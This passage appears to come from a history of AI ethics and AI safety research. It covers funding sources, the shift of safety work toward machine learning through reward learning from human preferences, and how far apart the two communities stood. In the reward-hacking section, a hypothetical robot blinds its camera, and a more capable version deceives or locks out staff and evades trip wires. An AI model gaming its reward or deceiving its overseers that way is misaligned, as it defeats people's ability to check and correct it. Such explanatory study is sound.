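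The donors chose the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society as "anchor institutions". They explained in the Knight Foundation's *AI Fund FAQ* that two universities could bring together a range of voices "that might not be possible with industry-driven or other efforts". The companies' own Partnership on AI was then four months old. The new fund also had industry ties. Microsoft had completed its $26 billion purchase of LinkedIn the month before, as GeekWire pointed out, and Hoffman soon joined Microsoft's board.

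The FAQ also praised the anchor institutions' earlier work, such as the Media Lab's Moral Machine, a website that had collected 2.5 million answers about whom a driverless car should save in a crash. Crawford and Calo had called this question unhelpful three months earlier.

The fund made its first grants later in 2017. MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M* lists media and the quality of information, criminal justice, and autonomous vehicles as its subjects. The two anchor institutions received $5.9 million, or 78% of the money, and both had seats on the board that awarded it. The fund planned no open call for proposals, so outsiders' chances depended on whom they already knew, much as they did at Open Philanthropy.

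Seven other organisations shared the remaining $1.7 million, an average of about $240,000 each:

- AI Now, for research on bias, data collection and healthcare;
- FAT/ML, for a research conference;
- Data & Society, a New York institute, for studies of the human labour hidden inside "intelligent" systems;
- Access Now, for guidelines on people's rights under Europe's new data protection law;
- the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, for work on interpretability;
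- Digital Asia Hub in Hong Kong and ITS Rio in Brazil, for work on AI in their own regions.

The Leverhulme Centre belonged to both communities. Farquhar's survey of safety funding, published on AI Impacts, counted it among the new centres for safety research. Farquhar also mentioned the $27 million fund as a possible source of money for safety researchers whose grants would end in 2018, though he noted that its plans were still unspecified. None of the three subjects the fund chose concerned the control of advanced AI.

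### Grants from government and companies

In 2019 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Amazon agreed to spend up to $10 million each over three years on fairness in AI, according to ASME's *National Science Foundation and Amazon Team up to Pursue Fairness*. NSF offered up to $9.5 million to its 2022 winners, and Amazon Science counted thirteen projects, so the average was about $730,000, roughly four times the average award in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition. NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* says that NSF's published awards leave out Amazon's share, so adding them up gives too low a figure.

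Three of the winning teams in 2021 were at Carnegie Mellon. *CMU Researchers Win NSF-Amazon Fairness in AI Awards* (Spice, 2021) quotes Carnegie Mellon professor Jason Hong on the kind of problem the programme was meant to address. One of his examples was software that shows advertisements for better-paid jobs only to men, which is close to what Datta and Tschantz had tested for in 2014.

Amazon had no part in choosing the winners, but it could still influence what people proposed, because NSF's *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI* recommended framing research questions around real data and systems so that technology companies could apply the results quickly. This is a sensible way to get biased software fixed, but it gives less encouragement to someone who thinks a company should not sell the software at all. The public had learned in 2018 that Amazon was selling facial recognition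 to police departments.

Companies also funded institutes. Facebook gave $7.5 million in January 2019 for an AI ethics centre in Munich. AI Now took money from Microsoft, Google and DeepMind, as well as the 2017 fund and the MacArthur Foundation.

FAccT published an unusually detailed account of its dependence on companies in *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (Barocas and Hildebrandt, 2023). The review reported that sponsors gave $365,000 in 2022, enough to cover nearly half the conference's costs, and that 71% of this came from companies. DeepMind, Sony AI and Amazon each gave $75,000, as did Luminate, a foundation that Omidyar had also created. The Sloan Foundation gave $20,000 and MacArthur gave $10,000.

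The conference's steering committee voted on possible sponsors that year and rejected Google and Meta but accepted DeepMind, which Google's parent company owned. Barocas and Hildebrandt admitted that the committee might be rejecting companies that had recently been in the news while accepting others much like them.

### Did company money shape the field?

Ochigame, the former Media Lab researcher, made the most sweeping accusation, in The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019). The article draws on 14 months in the AI ethics group of Joichi Ito, the lab's director, and on internal emails and meetings. (Omidyar also funds the Intercept, as the article discloses.)

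The article sets out three ways a government can treat a technology: leave ethics to the companies, require technical adjustments that cost them little, or restrict or ban the technology. Companies can accept either of the first two. Research on making facial recognition equally accurate for everyone helps them because it suggests that technical adjustments are enough. In 2019, while San Francisco and three other cities banned government use of the technology, Microsoft was lobbying in Washington state for a milder law that required tests for bias.

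Ochigame's best evidence comes from the Partnership on AI, whose staff asked academic members in November 2018 to help with a statement on a California bill that would end cash bail but expand the use of risk scores. Ochigame and three colleagues opposed any use of the scores and thought the draft treated bias as a flaw that better data could fix. Ito agreed in private, writing that the partnership's members "water down stuff we try to say". The final statement did add that many experts opposed detaining anyone based on a score alone. Ochigame considered this an easy concession for companies that didn't sell risk scores.

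This is good evidence about one organisation, but it does not support the article's larger claim that a corporate lobby "conjured" the field. FAT/ML first met in 2014, Cathy O'Neil had started her work before that, and ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS was independent of Silicon Valley. Research on bias also did not always lead to mild laws. Campaigners for bans on facial recognition used the error rates that Buolamwini and Gebru had published while Gebru was at Microsoft.

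In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) tried to measure how common company money was. They searched the websites and CVs of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for grants or awards from any of 14 technology companies. They counted anyone who had written at least one paper since 2015 on the ethics or social effects of AI as working on AI ethics.

| Professors | Had company funding | Had none | Unknown | Share with funding, where known |
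|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% |
| Working on AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% |

The share for ethics is 58% among the known cases, but it could be from 39% to 71% depending on the 16 unknown ones. The 58% is also the same as the share for AI professors in general, which suggests that companies funded a great deal of computer science rather than singling out their critics. Abdalla and Abdalla could reply that the money matters more in ethics, where researchers have to judge the companies' products. They thought that anyone who studied a technology's effects on society should be financially independent of the companies that made it.

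When they also counted past jobs, internships and doctoral fellowships, 32 of the 33 ethics professors whose history they knew had some tie to a company. That definition is so broad that it would include Mohamed Abdalla, a former Google intern.

Instead of comparing what funded and unfunded professors concluded, the study relied on an analogy with the tobacco industry, which it acknowledged was imperfect. Tobacco companies paid for a lot of sound science, but they steered it towards harmless questions, such as the basic biology of cancer or whether keeping pet birds causes lung disease. Peer review did not prevent this, because reviewers check whether a paper answers its question correctly and rarely ask who chose the question. If technology companies have a similar effect, the damage will be difficult to measure because it will consist of studies that nobody proposed.

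*Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) describes a case where the company did help choose the question. Pymetrics sold a program that tested job applicants and scored them by how closely they resembled an employer's successful staff. It paid researchers at Northeastern University to audit the program and agreed with them on what the audit would cover. The researchers checked whether the program met an American guideline that each group's pass rate should be at least four-fifths of the most successful group's. If half of the men pass, for example, at least 40% of the women should. The program met the guideline, FAccT published their audit paper in 2021, and Pymetrics advertised its product as "independently audited".

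Four of the paper's eight authors worked for Pymetrics, including its chief executive, and the lead author sat on FAccT's executive committee. The paper disclosed the funding and said the company had not altered the methods or results. Young and colleagues objected that the audit accepted the company's narrow idea of fairness, and they doubted that anyone would have submitted the paper if the program had failed. They did not show that the result was wrong. One paper from a whole conference can't show how often such things happen, but the phrase "independently audited" was clearly misleading, and FAccT's approval made the claim more persuasive.

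Researchers may also need to work with companies to get access to their systems. Datta and Tschantz could test Google's advertisements from outside, but the Northeastern team needed Pymetrics to show them its code. Abdalla and Abdalla conceded that critical work is nearly impossible without such access, and wanted laws requiring companies to give it.

Barocas and Hildebrandt defended sponsorship on several grounds. FAccT spent $190,000 in 2022 on travel and accessibility grants, which helped students and people from poorer countries attend. If it relied on foundations instead, it might draw money away from civil society groups that could not turn to companies. They described sponsorship as a kind of tax on the businesses contributing most to the problems, and noted that foundations are seldom independent either, because their money often comes from technology fortunes and they invest it in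 the same companies. Sponsors had no say over papers, speakers or how FAccT spent the money.

These rules would stop a sponsor from buying a particular result. They are less useful against the slower influence that Abdalla and Abdalla described, which occurs without anyone giving instructions. A quarter of FAccT's 72 steering committee members had ties to companies that often sponsored conferences. Seven worked for or with Microsoft, including Barocas, whom the review described as "himself conflicted". The review recommended that no sponsor provide more than 20% of the total, but this would have changed little, since the largest sponsors had each given 20.5% in 2022. FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy* later added that taking an organisation's money does not mean endorsing it.

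Young and colleagues published their attack at FAccT itself, which suggests that the sponsors were not silencing critics. The researchers had anticipated this defence and argued that critics who take part help make the rest of the conference look respectable.

### Foundation pledges, 2023 to 2026

Foundations promised much larger sums after ChatGPT's release. On 1 November 2023, as Britain opened its summit on AI safety, US Vice-President Kamala Harris announced in London that ten foundations had committed more than $200 million to AI in the public interest. In her speech she asked whether it was not "existential for him" when an old man lost his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm.

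In October 2025 ten foundations, including six from the 2023 group, launched a coalition called Humanity AI and promised $500 million over five years. The members include Ford, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla and Omidyar Network. The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2025) described their aim as reducing the control that AI's wealthy developers have over the technology. But some of the foundations' own money comes from technology and finance. The Siegel Family Endowment, for example, belongs to the hedge fund billionaire David Siegel. According to Ochigame, Siegel had proposed to Ito that technology companies regulate themselves.

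Most of the $500 million is not in a common fund. According to the MacArthur Foundation, members make their own grants in at least one of five areas: democracy, education, culture, work and security. MacArthur's first $10 million included $2 million for AI Now's work on national security and $500,000 for Data & Society. A foundation that already funded projects on schools or jobs could probably count some of them towards its share, so it is unclear how much of the total is new money.

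The common fund is much smaller. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists ten grants of $500,000, including one each to AI Now, Gebru's institute DAIR and the Partnership on AI. Another $3 million will fund meetings in public libraries where people discuss how their communities should use AI. The remaining $10 million is for projects led by the people AI affects, such as workers, artists and students, through an open call that Humanity AI (2026) announced in September.

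Little of this resembles the research presented at the first FAT/ML workshop. The grants closest to ProPublica's work on COMPAS went to the Pulitzer Center, which received $500,000 from the common fund and $1 million from MacArthur to support journalists who report on AI. The foundations now spend more on policy work and public participation, and a smaller share of their money on tests of particular systems.

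The OpenAI Foundation's $50 million People-First AI Fund supports American non-profits that use AI to improve their services, according to fundsforNGOs' *Applications open for People-First AI Fund (United States)* (2026). The fund increases the use of AI but does not pay anyone to study AI's harms.

### The two sides compared

The table lists promises, which funders may take years to pay.

| Commitment | Side | Announced | Amount | Period | Average per year |
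|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute competition | Safety | 2015 | About $7 million | About 3 years | $2.3 million |
| Ethics and Governance of AI Fund | Ethics | January 2017 | $27 million | Not stated | – |
| Open Philanthropy to OpenAI | Safety | March 2017 | $30 million | 3 years | $10 million |
| Open Philanthropy to CSET | Safety (policy) | January 2019 | $55 million | 5 years | $11 million |
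| NSF and Amazon | Ethics | 2019 | Up to $20 million | 3 years | $6.7 million |
| Ten foundations | Ethics | November 2023 | Over $200 million | Not stated | – |
| Humanity AI | Ethics | October 2025 | $500 million | 5 years | $100 million |

The 2017 fund's $27 million was about four times Farquhar's estimate of all safety spending in 2016, but that compares several years of funding with one year of spending. Spread evenly over four years, the money would have come to about $6.8 million a year, which is almost exactly the 2016 estimate and less than the $10.5 million Farquhar forecast for 2017.

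In early 2017, AI safety and AI ethics research probably had similar amounts of funding, and both had very little. Ethics research may have had more, because these figures leave out ordinary university posts and science grants, which supported many of the lawyers and social scientists who worked on it. Open Philanthropy's grants to OpenAI and CSET then gave safety far more than ethics, if money for a company and a policy institute counts as safety funding.

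Ethics funding has since caught up with safety funding in headline figures, but those figures cover different things. Humanity AI's average of $100 million a year is close to the $111 million that the main safety funders gave in 2024. The coalition's money also covers art and education, and the safety figure leaves out spending by AI companies and the British government. Ethics research has no yearly count like Farquhar's, so a more precise comparison would be guesswork.

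### Did any funder switch sides?

Ethics research and safety research had different main donors. Musk, Moskovitz and Tallinn paid for much of the early safety research, and none of them contributed to the 2017 fund. If the Knight Foundation had not given $5 million to that fund, it would probably have spent the money on journalism or cities. No major foundation is known to have cancelled grants for fairness research to pay for work on superintelligence, or the reverse.

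A few funders supported both near-term and long-term work. Hoffman was among OpenAI's first donors in December 2015, thirteen months before he gave to the ethics fund. The Leverhulme Trust gave £10 million to its Cambridge centre, whose director, Stephen Cave, co-wrote the paper on bridging near-term and long-term concerns. DeepMind and OpenAI, which both employed safety researchers, sponsored FAccT in 2021.

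NSF comes closest to having switched from funding fairness research to funding safety research. Its fairness programme with Amazon made its last planned awards in 2022, and in 2023 it started a programme on safe machine learning with Open Philanthropy. An outside partner shared the cost of each programme, so the partners' interests may explain the change better than any decision by NSF that safety mattered more. NSF had also funded fairness research before Amazon joined, according to Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021), and could continue to do so through its ordinary grants.

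The two sides still had separate donors in the autumn of 2026, when each had an open call worth about $10 million. Humanity AI sought community-led projects, while Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China could help make advanced AI safe. An audit of a bank's lending software would not have been an obvious fit for either call. Humanity AI puts automated lending decisions under security, one of the two areas its open call excludes.

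## How safety researchers recast their problems as machine learning

Safety funders wanted research that would still matter for machines far more capable than any that existed, but researchers could run experiments only on the machines they had. In 2014, research on controlling superintelligence was still largely philosophy and mathematics. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind were studying the same problems in video games, and by 2022 OpenAI was selling language models trained with one of their methods.

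### The same headings for near and far

The 2015 open letter endorsed a document on research priorities, which divided the work into short-term and long-term. But Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, used the same four headings for the technical work in both halves:

- **verification:** proving that a system has the properties its designers specified ("Did I build the system right?");
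- **validity:** making sure that a system which meets its specification doesn't also do something unwanted ("Did I build the right system?");
- **security:** keeping outsiders from manipulating it;
- **control:** making sure people can still correct it once it is running.

Under these headings, superintelligence looked like a harder case of an ordinary engineering problem. Control covered both the short-term problem of handing a self-driving car back to its driver and the long-term problem of a machine that resists being switched off. Security meant stopping hackers, and later also building a container that a dangerous system could not escape.

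Russell and colleagues justified the long-term half by comparing it to home insurance, which people buy even though their house will probably never burn down. For this argument, readers only had to accept that very capable AI was a real possibility.

Their short-term half also covered jobs, privacy, weapons and legal liability. It mentioned in passing that automation might widen racial and gender inequality, but did not list biased decisions as a problem.

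### Five problems and a cleaning robot

In June 2016 six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which dropped the division between short-term and long-term risks. The paper discussed "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. It mentioned superintelligence mainly to set it aside, arguing that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents productively, and that invoking them could lead to vague speculation.

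They illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean |
| Reward hacking | Earn its reward without cleaning |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a lost phone along with the sweet wrappers, because nobody can check every decision |
| Safe exploration | Try out a wet mop on an electrical socket |
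| Distributional shift | Wash an office pet with soap, having never met one in training |

Each problem came with experiments that a graduate student could run. In one, a simulated machine has to move a block through a room full of vases and avoid them without being told to. The room changes every time, so the machine can't memorise a safe route.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces several of these problems to philosophers' worries about superintelligence. Negative side effects are a mild form of the paperclip problem, and scalable oversight is a small version of supervising a machine cleverer than its supervisors. A researcher who thought Bostrom's scenarios absurd could still work on how to stop a robot from knocking over a vase.

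Amodei and colleagues worded their paper carefully but still addressed long-term risk. They cited Bostrom, discussed how a machine might resist being shut down, and expected the problems they described to become more important as AI improved. They also admitted that the risk of larger accidents was difficult to gauge.

### A reward for no visible mess

Reward hacking is the clearest example of how a problem in an office could become a catastrophe. Suppose the robot earns one point for every minute its camera detects no mess, and it has an hour in an office with ten messes. Cleaning up a mess takes five minutes, and covering it with a rug takes one.

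| What the robot does | Minutes until it sees no mess | Points in the hour | Messes cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans everything | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Covers everything | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| Switches off its camera | 0 | 60 | 0 |

A program that tries all three and keeps whatever scores best will end up with its camera off, even though nothing has malfunctioned. The designers wanted a clean office but rewarded the robot for seeing no dirt. The first follows from the second only if the robot has no way to change what it sees except by cleaning.

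The obvious fixes also have problems. If the designers reward the robot for each mess it cleans, it can earn more by making messes. Russell and colleagues described a vacuum cleaner that does this by repeatedly dumping its dirt and sucking it up again. If the reward depends on whether a person thinks the office looks clean, the robot can earn it by hiding the mess from that person. Capping the reward doesn't help either, because a robot that can't see can still get the maximum.

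Amodei and colleagues suggested several partial defences. Designers could combine different measures of success, or use a second program to search for cases where the reward is wrong. They could also set "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that a well-behaved robot would leave alone, to alert people when a robot started cheating. But a capable enough system might recognise a trip wire and avoid it while cheating elsewhere.

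In an ordinary office, someone soon notices the dirt and turns the camera back on. A far more capable system with the same reward would also score best with the camera off, but it could foresee that someone would turn the camera back on and end the easy points. Because it could also act outside the room, it could deceive the staff or lock them out and keep earning more than half a million points a year.

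This last step assumes that the capable system chooses plans by how much reward they will bring over a long period. Training with a reward does not guarantee that, and might only leave the system with habits that happened to earn reward during training. Researchers can show in a small system that a badly chosen reward leads to hidden messes, but they can't learn from that system what a machine able to foresee the repair would do.

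### Learning from human preferences

If people can't write down the right reward, a program might learn it from their judgements. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, tried this at OpenAI and DeepMind. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can, but replaced the usual reward with one that a second program learned from people. The method repeats four steps:

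1. The program plays a game or moves a simulated robot.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. A neural network called a reward model learns to predict these choices.
4. The program trains to earn the reward that the model predicts, which produces new behaviour to compare.

The reward model gives each moment of a clip a number. If R_A and R_B are the totals for clips A and B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is:

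P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

Two clips with equal totals have an even chance of being picked. If A's total is 3 and B's is 2, the chance that the person picks A is about 73%. The penalty for each choice is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if they pick B. Training adjusts the model to minimize the sum of these penalties. Chess ratings work on the same principle, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds that one will beat the other.

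The formula treats people's mistakes as random. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that someone had answered without regard to the clips. But people may make the same mistake consistently. *B-Pref* (2021), a set of tests for methods of this kind, warned that ignoring such biases could lead a model to infer the wrong preferences.

The method needed surprisingly little human time.

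| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Nearly as good as training with the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | As good or better on some games, but never passed the first level of Qbert |
| Backflips by a simulated one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright, after less than an hour of feedback |

The contractors typically took three to five seconds to make a comparison. For an Atari game, their work would have cost about $36 at the American minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. The backflip is the most telling result, because people can easily recognise a good backflip but would find it hard to write a formula for one.

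Reward hacking also appeared in these experiments. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the program playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so its rallies never ended. The reward model had learned only part of the goal. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the program's behaviour changes. Such feedback works as long as a person watching the clip can see what is wrong.

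### From video games to chatbots

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to writing, which is harder to judge than a backflip. The researchers asked people to choose the best of four pieces of text and used their choices to train OpenAI's GPT-2. About 5,000 choices were enough to teach the model a style, and people then preferred its writing to the original model's 86% of the time.

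Training models to summarise articles took 60,000 human judgements. The models became what Ziegler and colleagues called "smart copiers", taking whole sentences from an article and skipping the irrelevant opening. People preferred these summaries to ones written by humans, but not to the article's first three sentences.

One possible reason is that some of the people judging the summaries used copying as a quick check on accuracy. If so, the model had learned to produce work that was easy to approve, which is close to hiding the mess. But copying is also a good way to be accurate, and nobody had told the judges to mark it down. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

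Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned the method into a product. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers for GPT-3 to imitate and then ranked the model's own answers. Most of the requests they worked from came from OpenAI's customers. People preferred the answers of one of the resulting InstructGPT models, which had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

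OpenAI used much the same method for ChatGPT, which it released that November, and other companies trained their chatbots in similar ways. Safety researchers had developed the technique partly out of concern about very capable machines, and it became one of the main reasons people found chatbots useful.

The method made the models better at following instructions than at avoiding harm. InstructGPT usually followed instructions even when the result could be harmful, and it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be as biased as possible. Companies later trained their models to refuse more requests, which Ouyang and colleagues had said was possible with this method.

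### MIRI's mathematics

MIRI doubted that testing could ever be enough. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, described a program that evolved electronic circuits. Researchers wanted a circuit that generated its own regular signal, but the program produced one that used part of the circuit board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. A test on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant would never have revealed this.

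Amodei and colleagues cited the same radio as a sign that reward hacking was common enough in existing systems to study by experiment. MIRI thought it showed why experiments would miss whatever a much cleverer machine might think of, and why people needed to understand mathematically what such a machine was doing before they built it.

Soares and Fallenstein compared the task to the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches through the tree of possible moves. Nobody could build the whole tree, but programmers now knew what their shortcuts had to approximate. MIRI wanted a similar description of the ideal for intelligence in general.

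MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six supporting papers, on subjects such as how a machine should reason about mathematical facts it hasn't yet proved and how to build one that accepts correction. One problem concerns a machine built to make as much diamond as possible, whose designers define diamond as an arrangement of atoms. If the machine then learns that quantum physics describes the world better, it has to find "atoms" in a theory where they aren't basic. A goal such as human flourishing would be far harder to translate into a new theory.

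MIRI stayed outside the mainstream partly by choice. It looked for problems that few others were studying, and it left out program verification, which it considered crucial, because many researchers already worked on it. But in July 2016, a month after Amodei and colleagues' paper, MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced a second agenda, on machine learning, which was to take about half its time. MIRI renamed its first agenda, originally called "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests", to "Agent Foundations", which it said would help distinguish the two. In early 2021 its home page still described its work as "foundational mathematical research".

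MIRI was right that good behaviour in a weak system is poor evidence of how a much stronger one will behave. But its mathematics had a similar gap. A theorem about an ideal reasoner helps only if it applies to the machines companies build, and a large neural network does not come with the clear beliefs and goals that MIRI's theory describes. InstructGPT's makers could at least learn from experiments that they were wrong. MIRI's programme produced no method that companies used on a comparable scale.

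### What the change gained and lost

The recast problems spread well beyond the people who had started with superintelligence. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) adopted all five for programs that improve by imitating natural selection. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) called Amodei and colleagues' paper a landmark and described simulated environments that researchers had since built to test for such failures. In one, a machine has to reach its destination without changing its surroundings in a way it can't reverse.

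The usable methods matter as much as the recruits. A company under pressure to launch products is unlikely to adopt a safety technique that makes them much worse. Researchers call this loss of performance an "alignment tax". Ouyang and colleagues found that their training made GPT-3 worse at some standard tests, but mixing in some of its original training removed most of the loss.

They also acknowledged that by working on existing models, they did "not directly" face the problems that arise only with superhuman systems. But they could see what worked, and they argued that this feedback was essential. They pointed out that several proposals for controlling superhuman AI used their method as a building block.

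The less favourable reading is that researchers moved towards whatever they could publish or sell. Customers will pay for a chatbot that follows instructions, but none are asking for proof that a future machine won't deceive its makers. Contractors who rank answers to customers' requests tend to reward helpfulness, so a company can spend heavily on "alignment" and mostly get a better product. Academic researchers face a similar temptation, because a paper is easier to publish if it improves a score on a well-known test.

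Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked whether such scores measured safety. They gave 26 chat models twelve tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and used a statistical technique to reduce each model's results to one capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the rankings matched. A correlation of 100% would mean that the rankings were identical, and a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to do worse on the safety test.

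| Safety test | What a good score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on oversight) | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33% |
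| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to get round safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Scores on about half the safety tests largely tracked capability. A company could therefore train a bigger model, get a higher score on TruthfulQA, and advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues called this "safetywashing" and suggested three causes: companies want good publicity, researchers want grants, and people assume that anything from a safety team must be safety research. They did not measure how common each cause was, but Open Philanthropy had already worried in 2017 that some of its grantees were relabelling existing work.

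The study is stronger evidence against the tests than against the methods. It compared different models, and a larger model can do better on TruthfulQA without any safety work. A fairer way to judge a method is to apply it to one model and see what changes. InstructGPT had the same design as GPT-3 but gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often, so greater size can't explain the improvement. Ren and colleagues accepted that such comparisons are more informative but found that researchers often abandon them once a test becomes popular.

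A high correlation suggests that ordinary progress will probably improve the score anyway, and that safety researchers should spend their time on something else, even if the problem is important. Problems with negative correlations are better candidates for their work. Larger models flattered their users more and answered questions about weapons more accurately, so waiting for better models would have made both problems worse.

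### Where the work met ethics research

Bigger models did not reliably solve the problem of bias either. Scores on the three main bias tests in Ren and colleagues' study correlated only weakly with capability, though scores on two others correlated strongly. Preference training also fell short. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT produced less toxic text when asked to be respectful, but it did not score significantly better than GPT-3 on two tests of bias. The concerns that had brought people to FAT/ML therefore still needed separate research.

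Amodei and colleagues had listed fairness, privacy and transparency as related subjects and expected a "fruitful intersection" with their own. One of their proposed experiments already concerned both safety and fairness. It involved training a speech recogniser on standard recordings, testing it on noisy and accented speech, and checking whether it could detect its own likely errors. A safety researcher would call the change in speech distributional shift, while a fairness researcher would ask whose accents were missing from the recordings and who would be harmed by the mistakes.

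Roytburg and Miller found two more subjects that the camps share. One is interpretability, which overlaps with ethics researchers' work on transparency and had already interested both camps in Montreal in 2015. The other is supervision. Scalable oversight and accountability both depend on people being able to check a complicated system. But the two sides may need different answers. Signs of a dangerous goal inside a network, for example, would not help a rejected loan applicant, who needs an understandable reason and a person with the power to act on it.

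Ethics research also drew on the five problems directly. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) used them, along with the cleaning robot example, to explain how an assistant might cause accidents.

Preference training raised the question of whose preferences should count, which ethics researchers had been asking for years. Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) had noted that MIRI's agenda did not directly address systems that serve several groups of people at once. Ouyang and colleagues devoted a section to the question, "Who are we aligning to?", and thanked Kate Crawford, among others, for discussing their approach. They answered that InstructGPT reflected the preferences of OpenAI's researchers and customers, and those of its contractors, who were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. The contractors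 agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

They suggested that when a text mainly affects a minority, the judgements of people from that group might deserve more weight. But to save money, they had usually asked only one contractor to judge each comparison, so for most of their data they could not tell where people disagreed.

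## How separate the two communities were

The two sides had different donors, conferences and company teams, but they shared some technical problems. Part of the apparent distance between them came from people using "near-term" and "long-term" for several distinctions at once.

### Four distinctions behind two words

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) compared other writers' definitions of the two terms and found them inconsistent. One guide to careers in AI policy defined near-term issues by timing, as those society was already "grappling with", but defined long-term issues by technology, as those that arose mainly, or to a much greater extent, with more advanced AI. Surveillance could meet both definitions, because people already face it and better AI could make it much worse.

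Prunkl and Whittlestone separated four things that the two words had combined:

- **capabilities:** whether the research is about current AI or much more advanced systems;
- **impacts:** whether it is about immediate effects on society or effects much further into the future;
- **certainty:** whether the effects are fairly well understood or speculative;
- **extremity:** whether the researcher studies effects of any size or gives priority to very large ones.

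All four are matters of degree. The first two are different meanings of "near" and "long", while the other two are closer to reasons for choosing a subject. The table shows where three issues fall on them.

| Issue | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A biased risk score in a court | Current | Immediate | Well documented | Serious for each defendant, limited in scale |
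| A superintelligence that escapes control | Far beyond current | Possibly permanent | Speculative | Could affect everyone |
| Lasting injustice from current systems | Current | Decades or more | Known cause, uncertain duration | Could affect a group for generations |

The third issue fits neither camp. Suppose a biased score keeps someone in jail before trial, and they lose their job and home. They are later arrested again, and the arrest becomes part of the data that trains the next scoring program. The program would be familiar to an ethics researcher and the time span to a longtermist, but each might leave the problem to someone else.

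Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected the long-lasting effects of existing AI, and said their own work was mostly on these effects. They placed AI Now firmly among groups studying the immediate effects of current systems. Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI studied the long-term effects of both current and advanced systems, and Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre covered a much wider range. The Cambridge Trust & Technology Initiative's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* gave AI in critical infrastructure as another issue that falls between the two camps.

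A forum post, *[Link and commentary] Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, doubted that lasting injustice counts as long-term. People who fear extinction often have centuries or more in mind, so an injustice that lasts fifty years is short by comparison. The objection fairly describes how longtermists talk, but it also supports Prunkl and Whittlestone's complaint, since the two sides could use "long-term" for periods that differ by a factor of ten or a hundred.

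The four dimensions still don't explain why someone chooses a subject. One person may study biased software because they think the worst-off should come first, and another because they expect advanced AI to be very far away. News of rapid progress should change the second person's priorities but not the first's. Such news changed Yoshua Bengio's mind, but there was little reason to expect it to persuade Kate Crawford.

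### Proposals for working together

Baum wanted to replace his "presentist" and "futurist" factions with "intellectualists", who would develop AI for its own sake, and "societalists", who would develop it for its effects on society. People worried about court software and people worried about superintelligence would then both be societalists. He also rewrote Crawford's attack on talk of superintelligence to target "intellectual triumphalism", the celebration of AI as a scientific achievement without regard to its consequences.

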